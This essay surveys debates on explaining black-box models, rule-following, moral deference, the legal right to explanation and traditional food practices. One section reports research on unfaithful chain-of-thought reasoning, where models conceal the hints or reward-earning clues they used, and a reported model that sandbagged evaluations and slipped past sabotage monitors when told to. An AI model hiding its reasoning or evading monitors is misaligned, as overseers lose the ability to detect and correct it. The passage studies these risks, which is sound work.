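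### Interpretable models or proven accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should usually build models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

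Rudin also doesn't accept a close match to a system's predictions as an explanation of them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores well and still give the wrong reason for them. She would call such a model a summary of the predictions.

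Rudin's case depends on her claim that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of past crimes. A set of three if-then rules using only those two features predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. Short rules also require fewer entries that someone could get wrong. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped her team correct the data and make better predictions.

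London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that when the most accurate system is opaque, doctors should ask for careful evidence of its accuracy before they ask for an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. He also warns that a theory of why a treatment should work can distract people from checking whether it does. This is a good reason not to accept a plausible mechanism in place of a trial.

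Rudin and London disagree less than their titles suggest. Rudin says that a choice between accuracy and readability is rare for structured data, and London says which to choose when it arises. Suzuki and Wang's theorem helps to show when the choice arises. Its inequality also applies to short, readable models, because such a model is its own complete explanation. A page of rules can't be expected to write good essays, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one to be worse than COMPAS at predicting rearrest.

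The remaining dispute is mainly about intermediate cases such as medical images, where deep networks have a real advantage but people can make parts of them readable. London's rule works well if the model's accuracy was measured on patients like the next one. If a hospital changes its cameras or treatments, the case for a slightly less accurate model that doctors can read becomes stronger. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

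Zerilli defends the partial explanations that Rudin rejects. He thinks a brief explanation that lets people predict what a system will do is often good enough for assessing its decisions. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one can predict a chess computer's moves without following its calculations, by treating it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Similarly, one might say that an image classifier takes snow in the background as a sign of a wolf. This explanation leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it shows that the classifier is using a bad reason.

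Zerilli even thinks that an explanation citing race could be valuable if it predicted COMPAS scores well, though he admits that it would mislead people if COMPAS used only factors correlated with race. Whether he or Rudin is right depends on what people want the explanation for. A campaigner could use it to check whether Black defendants get higher scores, but a defendant couldn't use it to find out whether correcting his criminal record would lower his score.

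Zerilli also cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid to show that people can predict COMPAS scores from age and past convictions. But the study measured how accurately COMPAS and a model using those two factors predicted crime, not how well the factors predicted COMPAS scores. Two models that are each right about 65% of people could disagree about as many as 70% of them. Rudin's three rules might therefore be a good replacement for COMPAS without reliably predicting its scores.

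### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often demand more openness from machines than from other people. In his later paper, Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. People accept a short statement that the ban will protect local parks, without asking for scans of the members' brains. He thinks they should accept a similar statement from a machine doing a similar job, unless there is a special reason not to.

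Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They discuss automated transport as one area where this double standard matters.

There are at least two practical grounds for asking more of machines. The demand is easier to meet, because a hospital can rerun a program on the same patient with one detail changed, which it can't do with a doctor who remembers the first answer. One program may also make the decisions that a thousand doctors used to make separately, so a single bad reason can affect far more patients. Neither ground implies that the machine must explain everything, and both would support testing it more thoroughly even if it gave no explanations.

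Zerilli acknowledges that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. Engineers may need them to repair a malfunction. A system may also rely on a correlation that no existing knowledge can explain, in which case knowing the system's reason doesn't help anyone judge the decision.

His case for equal treatment also assumes that machines don't have hidden motives. A parole officer may secretly want to help a friend, but a simple risk tool has no purpose beyond assigning scores. The assumption seems right for the systems he had in mind, which learn to match labels, but it is much less safe for language models that can produce an explanation as easily as a decision.

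### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision. People often fail to give one even when they are sincere. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

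Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that people often explain themselves by applying common beliefs about what influences a choice. Such an explanation can be true, since common beliefs are often right, but the person giving it may know no more about the cause than a bystander does. The stockings are an extreme case, because there was no difference in quality for the shoppers to report. A surgeon who explains why she avoided an artery may be much more reliable.

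Researchers can run a cleaner version of this experiment on language models by asking the same question with and without a possible influence. Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. It did so 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

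In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where using an irrelevant clue earned a high score. The models learned to use the clue in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed why the models gave the answers they did.

These are early-2025 models, and a model can copy a hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) studied harder tasks in which models had to work through several steps in writing, and found that the models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing. Written reasoning may therefore be a poor account of simple influences on an answer but a useful record of long calculations.

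Newer evidence suggests that even this record could become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

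Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when instructed, not how often it would do so otherwise. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks this suggests the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

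Design changes could leave even less of a model's reasoning in writing. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely unreadable. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo urged the company to help create an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

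Readers can check a model's proof without knowing how the model produced it, but a model's stated reason for a decision is harder to check. If the stated reason for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's debts, a reader can check the debts. But to find out whether they caused the rejection, the reader has to change the debt figures and run the model again.

### Whether explanations help the people who see them

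Even a faithful explanation is only useful if people can tell from it when to trust the system. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with an AI model's predictions, and some of those also had an explanation, a picture that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The researchers had deliberately made some models biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia whatever their X-rays looked like.

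Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations were supposed to help clinicians notice when a model was relying on the wrong thing, but clinicians who saw them still did far worse with a biased model than with no model. With biased models, the difference between clinicians who saw explanations and those who didn't was small enough to be chance. The experiment used written cases and one type of explanation, so it doesn't show that all explanations fail. A plain statement that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from age might have worked much better than a highlighted picture.

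*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. The figures for the standard model are consistent with a small benefit of this kind, but patients most need protection when a model makes mistakes. A hospital that wants explanations to help doctors catch those mistakes would have to test them on such a model and count how many mistakes the doctors catch.

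## Following and imposing rules that are justified only by results

A hospital may have good reason to adopt a policy of acting on an X-ray system's reports, because the policy helps more patients than it harms. That doesn't settle what a doctor should do about a particular report. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, argued that justifying a practice is different from justifying a particular action under it, and the two can require different kinds of reason.

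### The practice and the act

Rawls's main example was punishment. If a boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday, the answer is that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the answer is that it protects everyone else. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the first kind of answer as suited to a judge and the second to a legislator. A judge who jailed an innocent man to calm an angry town would be wrongly using the legislator's kind of reason to decide a single case. Rawls thought a legislator who cared about welfare would forbid this, because officials would abuse a power to frame people and nobody could be sure that a convict was guilty.

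This seems to suit people who follow a procedure that gives no reasons, since the judge can apply the law without knowing what good it does. But the argument is strongest for rules that define an activity. A baseball player can't sensibly ask for a fourth strike just this once, because strikes exist only under the rules of baseball. He can only suggest changing the game. Rawls contrasted such rules with rules of thumb, which sum up what has usually worked. The manioc recipe is a rule of thumb. A cook who bakes the root after letting it stand for one day has still baked it, and she can sensibly ask whether one day is enough. The doctor can ask a similar question about the X-ray report.

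### Obeying a useful rule without recalculating

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong when it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. People who instead judge each act by its own results often do so in a hurry and in their own favour, and someone who doesn't know why a rule works is badly placed to spot an exception.

Suppose the cook sometimes feels sure that a root is safe before its second day of standing. Skipping that day spares her family 1 unit of harm from hunger, while a poisonous meal does them 50 units of harm. If she is right 95 times in 100, acting on that feeling 100 times prevents 100 units of harm and causes 250. She would have to be right more than 98% of the time to do better than the rule. So it can be sensible to obey a rule even against a feeling that is nearly always correct.

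The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought some of his fellow utilitarians took this too far. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he attacked the view that we should normally judge an action only by whether it falls under an acceptable rule, and use consequences only to judge the rule. Suppose a visiting chemist tests the root after one day and finds it already harmless. A child in the house is weak with hunger. The family know the test is accurate, and no neighbour will hear about it and grow careless. Feeding the child now does some good and no harm. The cook knows the poison is gone, so insisting on the second day would not protect the child.

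Smart called this sort of obedience superstitious rule worship. In his half of the later book *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he used the same phrase for systems of duty that conflict with human welfare. He did not object to rules of thumb, and could agree that the cook should ignore a mere feeling that the root is safe.

An obvious reply is to have the rule tell people to wait two days unless an accurate test shows that the root is harmless. David Lyons showed in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that if one adds an exception wherever breaking the rule would have better results, the rule ends up permitting exactly what Smart would permit. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), argues that a code with endless exceptions wouldn't have the best results, once we count the burden of getting people to learn and accept it. The best code would include a rule about preventing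 disasters, though, which would presumably let the cook feed a starving child. In smaller matters, Hooker's theory can still require people to keep a rule when they know that breaking it would do slightly more good. He denies that this is inconsistent, because he defends the theory on the ground that it fits our considered moral convictions and doesn't start from a duty to maximise the good.

That defence may help someone who is keeping a promise, but it doesn't help someone who follows a recipe only for its results. If the cook knows that the results would be better without the second day, she has no other reason to wait, so Smart seems right about her. Such cases should be rare with procedures that give no reasons, though, because people usually have to know why a rule works to know that it doesn't apply. The chemist could test the root because he knew that the danger was cyanide, but a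 cook who doesn't know this can't tell a good test from a bad one.

### Doing right without knowing why

Moral advice can also be reliable and unexplained. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that, if the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says that she doesn't understand why. To understand why, she would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, both here and in similar cases.

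Hills thinks this matters because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Even if eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, their suffering isn't Eleanor's reason for giving it up. She also can't justify her choice to anyone except by citing her friend.

Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often ask for moral advice when a problem is hard or when they suspect themselves of bias, and that this is fine. In later work she argued that a person deserves credit for doing right if she wants to do right and knows what is right. Eleanor could meet both conditions. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) emphasises the people whom a bad decision would wrong. If Eleanor gets hard moral questions right 70% of the time and her friend 90%, she will make about 20 more mistakes in 100 decisions by relying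 on herself than by relying on her friend. It would be odd to make other people bear that risk for the sake of her own moral understanding.

Enoch's argument gives Eleanor a strong reason to take her friend's advice, but she may still lack an understanding of the reasons behind it, which is worth having. Without it, she won't know when her friend is away whether the verdict extends to eggs or lab-grown meat, just as an apprentice who doesn't know what the sinew on an arrow is for can't choose a good substitute.

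### Which moral intuitions deserve trust

Often the unexplained verdict comes from one's own intuition. Joshua Greene, in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings include emotional reactions, which are quick and often work well. But Greene argues that they can work well only because they have been shaped by experience, whether our ancestors' (through natural selection), our culture's, or our own. When we have too little of any such experience with a problem, he says, it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our intuitions about it were reliable, so we should depend more on conscious reasoning, the manual mode.

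One of his examples is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone drops a man from a footbridge into its path. In an experiment by Greene and colleagues, 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. The man dies for the same purpose either way. Greene concludes that the intuition depends partly on physical force, which hardly anyone would defend as morally important.

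Peter Railton gives intuition more credit in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He thinks it comes from a learning system that constantly updates our expectations of people and situations and can apply them to new cases. In informal polls, his students mostly rejected beckoning to a man so that he would step in front of the trolley and stop it. They mostly accepted pushing a passenger onto a terrorist's bomb to save everyone else on a bus, even though pushing takes force and beckoning doesn't. Railton suggests that people respond to what sort of person would do such a thing, and whether they could trust that person.

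Railton also discusses a well-known story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, and come to no harm. Many people condemn them but can't say why. He compares them with siblings who play one round of Russian roulette and survive. The game was still wrong because of the risk. Someone who condemns the first pair may likewise be responding to a real risk without being able to name it.

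A show of hands in a classroom is weak evidence, and at most it suggests that force isn't the whole explanation. Much depends on how much feedback moral life provides. Someone who humiliates a friend soon sees the hurt and may lose the friendship, but someone who votes for a harsher prison policy may never meet a prisoner. Even plenty of experience isn't enough, because feedback trains intuitions towards whatever is rewarded. People who grew up in slave-owning families knew slavery well, but few people around them would have corrected them for approving of it.

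### Using a reliable model on other people

Someone who follows an unexplained rule in their own life mostly bears the consequences themselves, whereas a court or a bank that uses one imposes them on other people. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a reliable process can justify believing a model's output even if nobody can explain it. But they deny that reliability also justifies using the model for decisions with serious moral consequences. They say people must be able to contest such decisions, and somebody must be accountable for them.

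Smart and colleagues' main example is a prisoner with a high risk score who can't tell the program about a circumstance it wasn't built to consider. Even if the score rests on an accurate rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners, that rate doesn't explain why he in particular would reoffend. They want institutions to add a "wrapper" of human procedures to such a model, through which people can challenge its outputs and hold its designers and users responsible.

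Their conclusion allows an unexplained model to be part of a justified arrangement, since a wrapper leaves the model as opaque as before. The complaint about group statistics also applies to a parole board, which has to generalise from earlier prisoners. And a wrapper can make results worse. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and human reviewers correct 6 of those errors but overturn 9 of the 90 correct decisions. The number of errors rises from 10 to 13. Smart and colleagues ask for careful testing of the human procedures, and an institution would need to count how often its reviewers are right as well as how often the model is.

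### A right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that such people have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan their lives so as to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. This interest matters especially in institutions that give some people authority over others and that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

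Evidence of unfairness isn't always enough for people to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. They could learn that they had scored "red" and still not see why the test might be an illegitimate reason for rejecting them. If employers also had to state why the test was relevant to the job, applicants could ask whether it was.

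Detailed explanations would be useless to most people, and explanations written for each person would cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, and free expert help in using it. She shows how much a general description can do with the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent people notices of welfare debts. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system would treat them as earning 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when they earned nothing. Anyone with seasonal work could see the mistake once they knew the rule, without an explanation of their own notice.

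But Robodebt used a simple rule that the government only had to disclose, whereas a neural network may have no such rule. Vredenburgh suggests keeping the complex model to make decisions and using a simpler one to explain them. Rudin objects to such explanations because the simpler model will sometimes be wrong about what the complex one does. An applicant might therefore do everything the simpler model requires and still be rejected by the complex one.

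Vredenburgh accepts that some systems can't be explained well enough. If such a system imposes serious harms or decides about things people are entitled to, and people can't learn how to comply, she thinks the right to explanation forbids its use. She allows vaguer explanations when a system distributes benefits such as jobs, as long as applicants are equally well placed to understand the criteria. So how much we would lose by respecting the right depends heavily on how many of the most accurate systems it would exclude, and in which fields.

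### Whether citizens can see how power is used

While Vredenburgh starts from the interests of each person a decision affects, Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the political community. He argues that power isn't normally permissible just because someone uses it for good ends. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation, and reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether they do. He calls this last condition publicity.

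Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies them secretly and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. Even if he is a constable, he can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that his order gives you any reason to obey.

The example supports publicity well, but it doesn't show that people need the reasons behind each decision. If the town had drawn the names in public, the constable could prove his appointment, although there would still be no reason the lot fell on him. Lazar mostly asks for explanations of whole decision systems. He thinks citizens should be able to learn what rules and data a system uses, whether a tiny change in the input would reverse its decision, and who is responsible for it. For some uses, such as military ones, he thinks explaining the system to the citizens' representatives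 is enough. An agency could provide much of this information about a black box.

Lazar also wants evidence that a system decides for the right reasons. He says that a community is less self-determining if it can't know why those who act in its name decide as they do. He compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by chance, does well. But the horoscope has no record to justify relying on it. Someone who follows an adviser with a long, carefully checked record has a reason for each choice, even without knowing the adviser's reasons. That person may still be less self-determining than someone who understands the choices, but the loss seems smaller than the horoscope example suggests.

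He replies more convincingly to people who would choose an unexplained treatment because it works better, as many would choose Hinton's AI surgeon. Doctors can measure a treatment's success in trials, patients often have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. All three conditions may be missing when a government predicts how people will behave. For example, if a state keeps everyone whom a program labels dangerous in prison, nobody can observe how many of them would have committed crimes outside, so the program's defenders lack the results they appeal to.

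### Justifying a model and contesting one decision

Even if an institution has shown that its model is reliable and fair overall, a person can still have a complaint about what it decided in their case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates these two matters, much as Rawls distinguishes a practice from an act. Developers and institutions have to justify using the model for everyone, and most people must rely on experts to check their work. To contest one decision, the person affected needs information that shows a serious possibility of error. Huang and Grote require enough information to trigger a review, which may be less than is needed to overturn the decision.

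In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Even if he accepts that the model is 95% accurate and that the hospital ran it correctly, he can still argue that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. A baseball player who agrees that he has had three strikes has no comparable complaint. A practice of following a statistical model therefore needs a way to reopen particular cases, because the model can be wrong even when applied correctly.

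Huang and Grote examine whether counterfactual explanations would help. These describe a change to a person's details that would have changed the model's output. A company might tell a rejected applicant that one more year of experience would have got him an interview. This could be true and help him with his next application without helping him appeal. It could also be true that he would have got the interview if he had been white, and the company has an obvious motive to tell him only about the experience.

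Checking for discrimination can also take many comparisons. A model that rejects a Black woman might also reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no features that an employer may not consider, there are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ combinations of changes to try. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their choice, with help from a case worker. The number is limited because repeated queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

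Taylor (2023), a critic of a right to explanation, argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes. Huang and Grote discuss a proposal that independent institutions should establish that models are safe, as they do for medicines.

Asking people to check their records is a much simpler safeguard, and sometimes the best one. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. If the bank asked applicants to check their records, she would find the error. A counterfactual explanation would reveal it only if it happened to include her debts.

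These safeguards catch different mistakes. An audit of outcomes can show that a lender rejects too many applicants from one group, which no single applicant could see. It won't correct Aisha's record, and it may miss Yaojun if people like him are rare. Someone choosing between paying for audits and paying for case workers needs to know which mistakes are more common and more harmful in that field. The arguments for and against a right to explanation don't supply those figures.

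### How the law treats decisions without reasons

Courts faced a version of this problem long before computers, because juries in many countries convict people without giving reasons. Richard Taxquet was one of several men tried in Belgium for the murder of André Cools, a former deputy prime minister. The jury answered 32 yes-or-no questions, only four of them about Taxquet, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that a fair trial doesn't require jurors to give reasons but does require safeguards that let the accused and the public understand the verdict, such as a judge's directions on the law and the evidence, precise questions to the jury, and avenues of appeal. It found that Belgium had breached Taxquet's right to a fair trial because the questions were too brief and general to show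 why the jury convicted him, and he couldn't appeal on the facts.

The ruling fits the view of Smart and colleagues that good procedures can make up for a missing explanation. It gives less support to replacing a jury with an opaque system. Taxquet's lawyers could hear the evidence put to the jurors and argue against it. A defendant given a risk score usually can't examine the thousands of other people's records the model was trained on, or question anyone about them.

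Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and the eighteenth-century English judge Lord Mansfield reportedly advised a judge sitting alone to give none either. John Stuart Mill retells the story in *A System of Logic* (1843). A man of practical good sense was about to govern a colony, where he would have to preside in court without legal training. Mansfield told him to decide boldly, because his decisions would probably be right, but never to give reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. Mill thought the governor's experience would guide him well, but he couldn't turn it into general principles, so any reason he gave would be an afterthought.

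This is close to Railton's view of intuition, and it may be good advice for avoiding false explanations. But it is much worse for the colonist who loses a case, because bad reasons would have given him something to appeal against. Giving no reasons would protect the governor's wrong decisions as well as his right ones. Mansfield also had no count of how often such governors were right. Greene would ask whether the governor's experience was with disputes like the ones he was about to judge.

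European law now requires more explanation when a computer makes the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Taylor's paper described whether this amounted to a right to explanation as legally controversial, but the EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

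The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't suffice, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see. The court therefore accepted the kind of counterfactual that Huang and Grote find too weak to support many appeals. But because a court or regulator can examine what the company wants to withhold, the customer has some protection against the company choosing whichever explanation suits it.

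Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes using a system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation may not have to give a faithful account of the model. A bank could say that a credit score counted heavily and that the applicant's debts were the main concern, even if nobody knew how the model had combined the debts with other information.

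The Act originally made Article 86 apply from August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for the listed uses that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its original date arguably still stands. But the article depends on the category of high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to use before the rules for that category apply in December 2027.

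## Case reports of traditional practices without known reasons

The evidence that old customs work comes mostly from case reports, in which a researcher describes one practice in one place and argues that it has a benefit its followers can't explain. Nobody can ask the people who developed these practices how they arrived at them. Some of the reports include careful measurements, while others offer only conjecture about what a ritual might have done.

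### Manioc

Tukanoan cooks grate bitter manioc (cassava), then wash the pulp to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the starch and fibre to stand for two days. Grating breaks open the plant's cells, which lets an enzyme release cyanide from the compound that stores it, and much of the cyanide then escapes into the air or water. In the 1980s the anthropologist Darna Dufour measured how well these methods removed the cyanide and found that they worked.

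In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich focuses on what happens when people shorten the traditional Amazonian method of processing manioc. The full method takes about a quarter of a woman's day. He imagines a mother who only boils the roots, because that removes the bitter taste, and so has more time for her children. When chronic cyanide poisoning appears years later, nobody connects it with the food. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. In his view, a cook does better to copy her elders exactly than to decide for herself which steps matter.

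Badly prepared manioc can make people ill the same day, but only after a large dose of cyanide, so the danger of smaller doses can stay hidden. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has described an outbreak in which people began to vomit and feel dizzy four to six hours after eating it. People can learn that such food is dangerous without centuries of cultural selection. Smaller doses are harder to detect. A four-hour soak hardly changes the cyanide in the roots, a soak of 18 to 24 hours can halve it, and several days can reduce it to less than a sixth. Suppose that raw roots contain 600 units of cyanide and that people feel ill after eating more than 400. Cooks could discover by trial and error that the roots need a day in water, which leaves 300 units. They would not feel ill at either 300 units or 100, so they could not discover the benefit of a longer soak in the same way.

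Evidence from central Africa supports the claim that shortcuts do harm. In the 1980s a new road let villagers in the Bandundu region of Zaire sell manioc in the capital, and many families soaked their roots for less time to get them to market sooner. Hans Rosling and other researchers linked the shorter soaking to outbreaks of konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. Konzo comes on suddenly, often after weeks of eating badly processed roots, so the harm can appear much sooner than in Henrich's story. Most people who eat the same food don't get konzo, though, which makes the cause hard to spot.

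Suppose a shortcut raises each person's yearly risk of paralysis from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A village of 100 people would then expect one case in ten years with the full recipe and three with the shortcut. Over those ten years, the village taking the shortcut would have a 20% chance of seeing no more than one case, and the village following the full recipe would have an 8% chance of seeing three or more. This supports Henrich's view that a cook couldn't learn the value of the slow steps from her own household. It also poses a problem for his account, because neighbours deciding whom to copy would have the same few cases to go on. Copying could still favour the full recipe, but only slowly and over many villages.

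The other main objection is that Amazonian cooks may have worked the method out for themselves. Growers bred both sweet and bitter kinds of manioc over thousands of years, so they must have been able to tell them apart. Insects, animals and thieves leave bitter roots alone, and people who plant them for that reason know that they are poisonous. Without knowing anything about cyanide, such people could have tried longer soaking or finer grating, noticed that the bread was less bitter or that fewer people felt sick, and kept the change.

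This probably can't be settled now, because the method is much older than any written account of it. Henrich's theory also allows for some experimenting, so the disagreement is over how much of the recipe people chose because they could see that it worked. That seems least likely for the two-day wait, though taste might have guided people there too if waiting made the bread more pleasant.

Researchers haven't found among Tukanoans the disorders that go with heavy manioc eating in Africa, but some of this difference may be due to diet rather than the recipe. The body uses sulphur from protein to dispose of cyanide, and Tukanoans eat fish, whereas konzo, one of those disorders, mostly strikes people who eat little protein. Dufour's measurements are better evidence for the recipe than the comparison with Africa, because they show what the steps do to the root.

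### Fish taboos in Fiji

Some fish that people eat in Fiji carry ciguatera, toxins that build up along the food chain and reach their highest levels in large predators. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island, where 58% of a random sample of adults said fish had poisoned them at least once. Acute symptoms lasted about a week on average, and the toxins can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk.

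The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods a pregnant woman must avoid. More than 87% named each of five sea creatures: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. All five can be poisonous, and villagers eat them regularly at other times. Almost nobody named fruit, yams or cassava. In his later book, Henrich says the women agreed much less about the reasons. Many didn't know and found the question odd, while others said eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

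To find out whether the taboos protect anyone, Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and every case of fish poisoning they could remember. The table gives the yearly rate of poisoning in different periods of the women's adult lives.

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year | Compared with other times |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 | −39% |
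| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | −31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | −61% |

The paper's main figures are reductions of 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. The 30% seems to refer to the last 28 weeks of pregnancy. This is the fairer comparison because many women can't stand the smell of any fish during the first three months.

These percentages are based on few poisonings. The women had been pregnant for an average of 2.7 years each, or about 200 years in total, so a rate of 0.043 corresponds to roughly nine poisonings, compared with about 14 at the usual rate. The statistical test may also make the result look stronger than it is. It compares each woman's rate in pregnancy with her own rate at other times and ranks the differences. A woman who remembers only one poisoning probably had it outside pregnancy, because that period is longer, so most women would show a lower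 rate in pregnancy even if the taboos had no effect.

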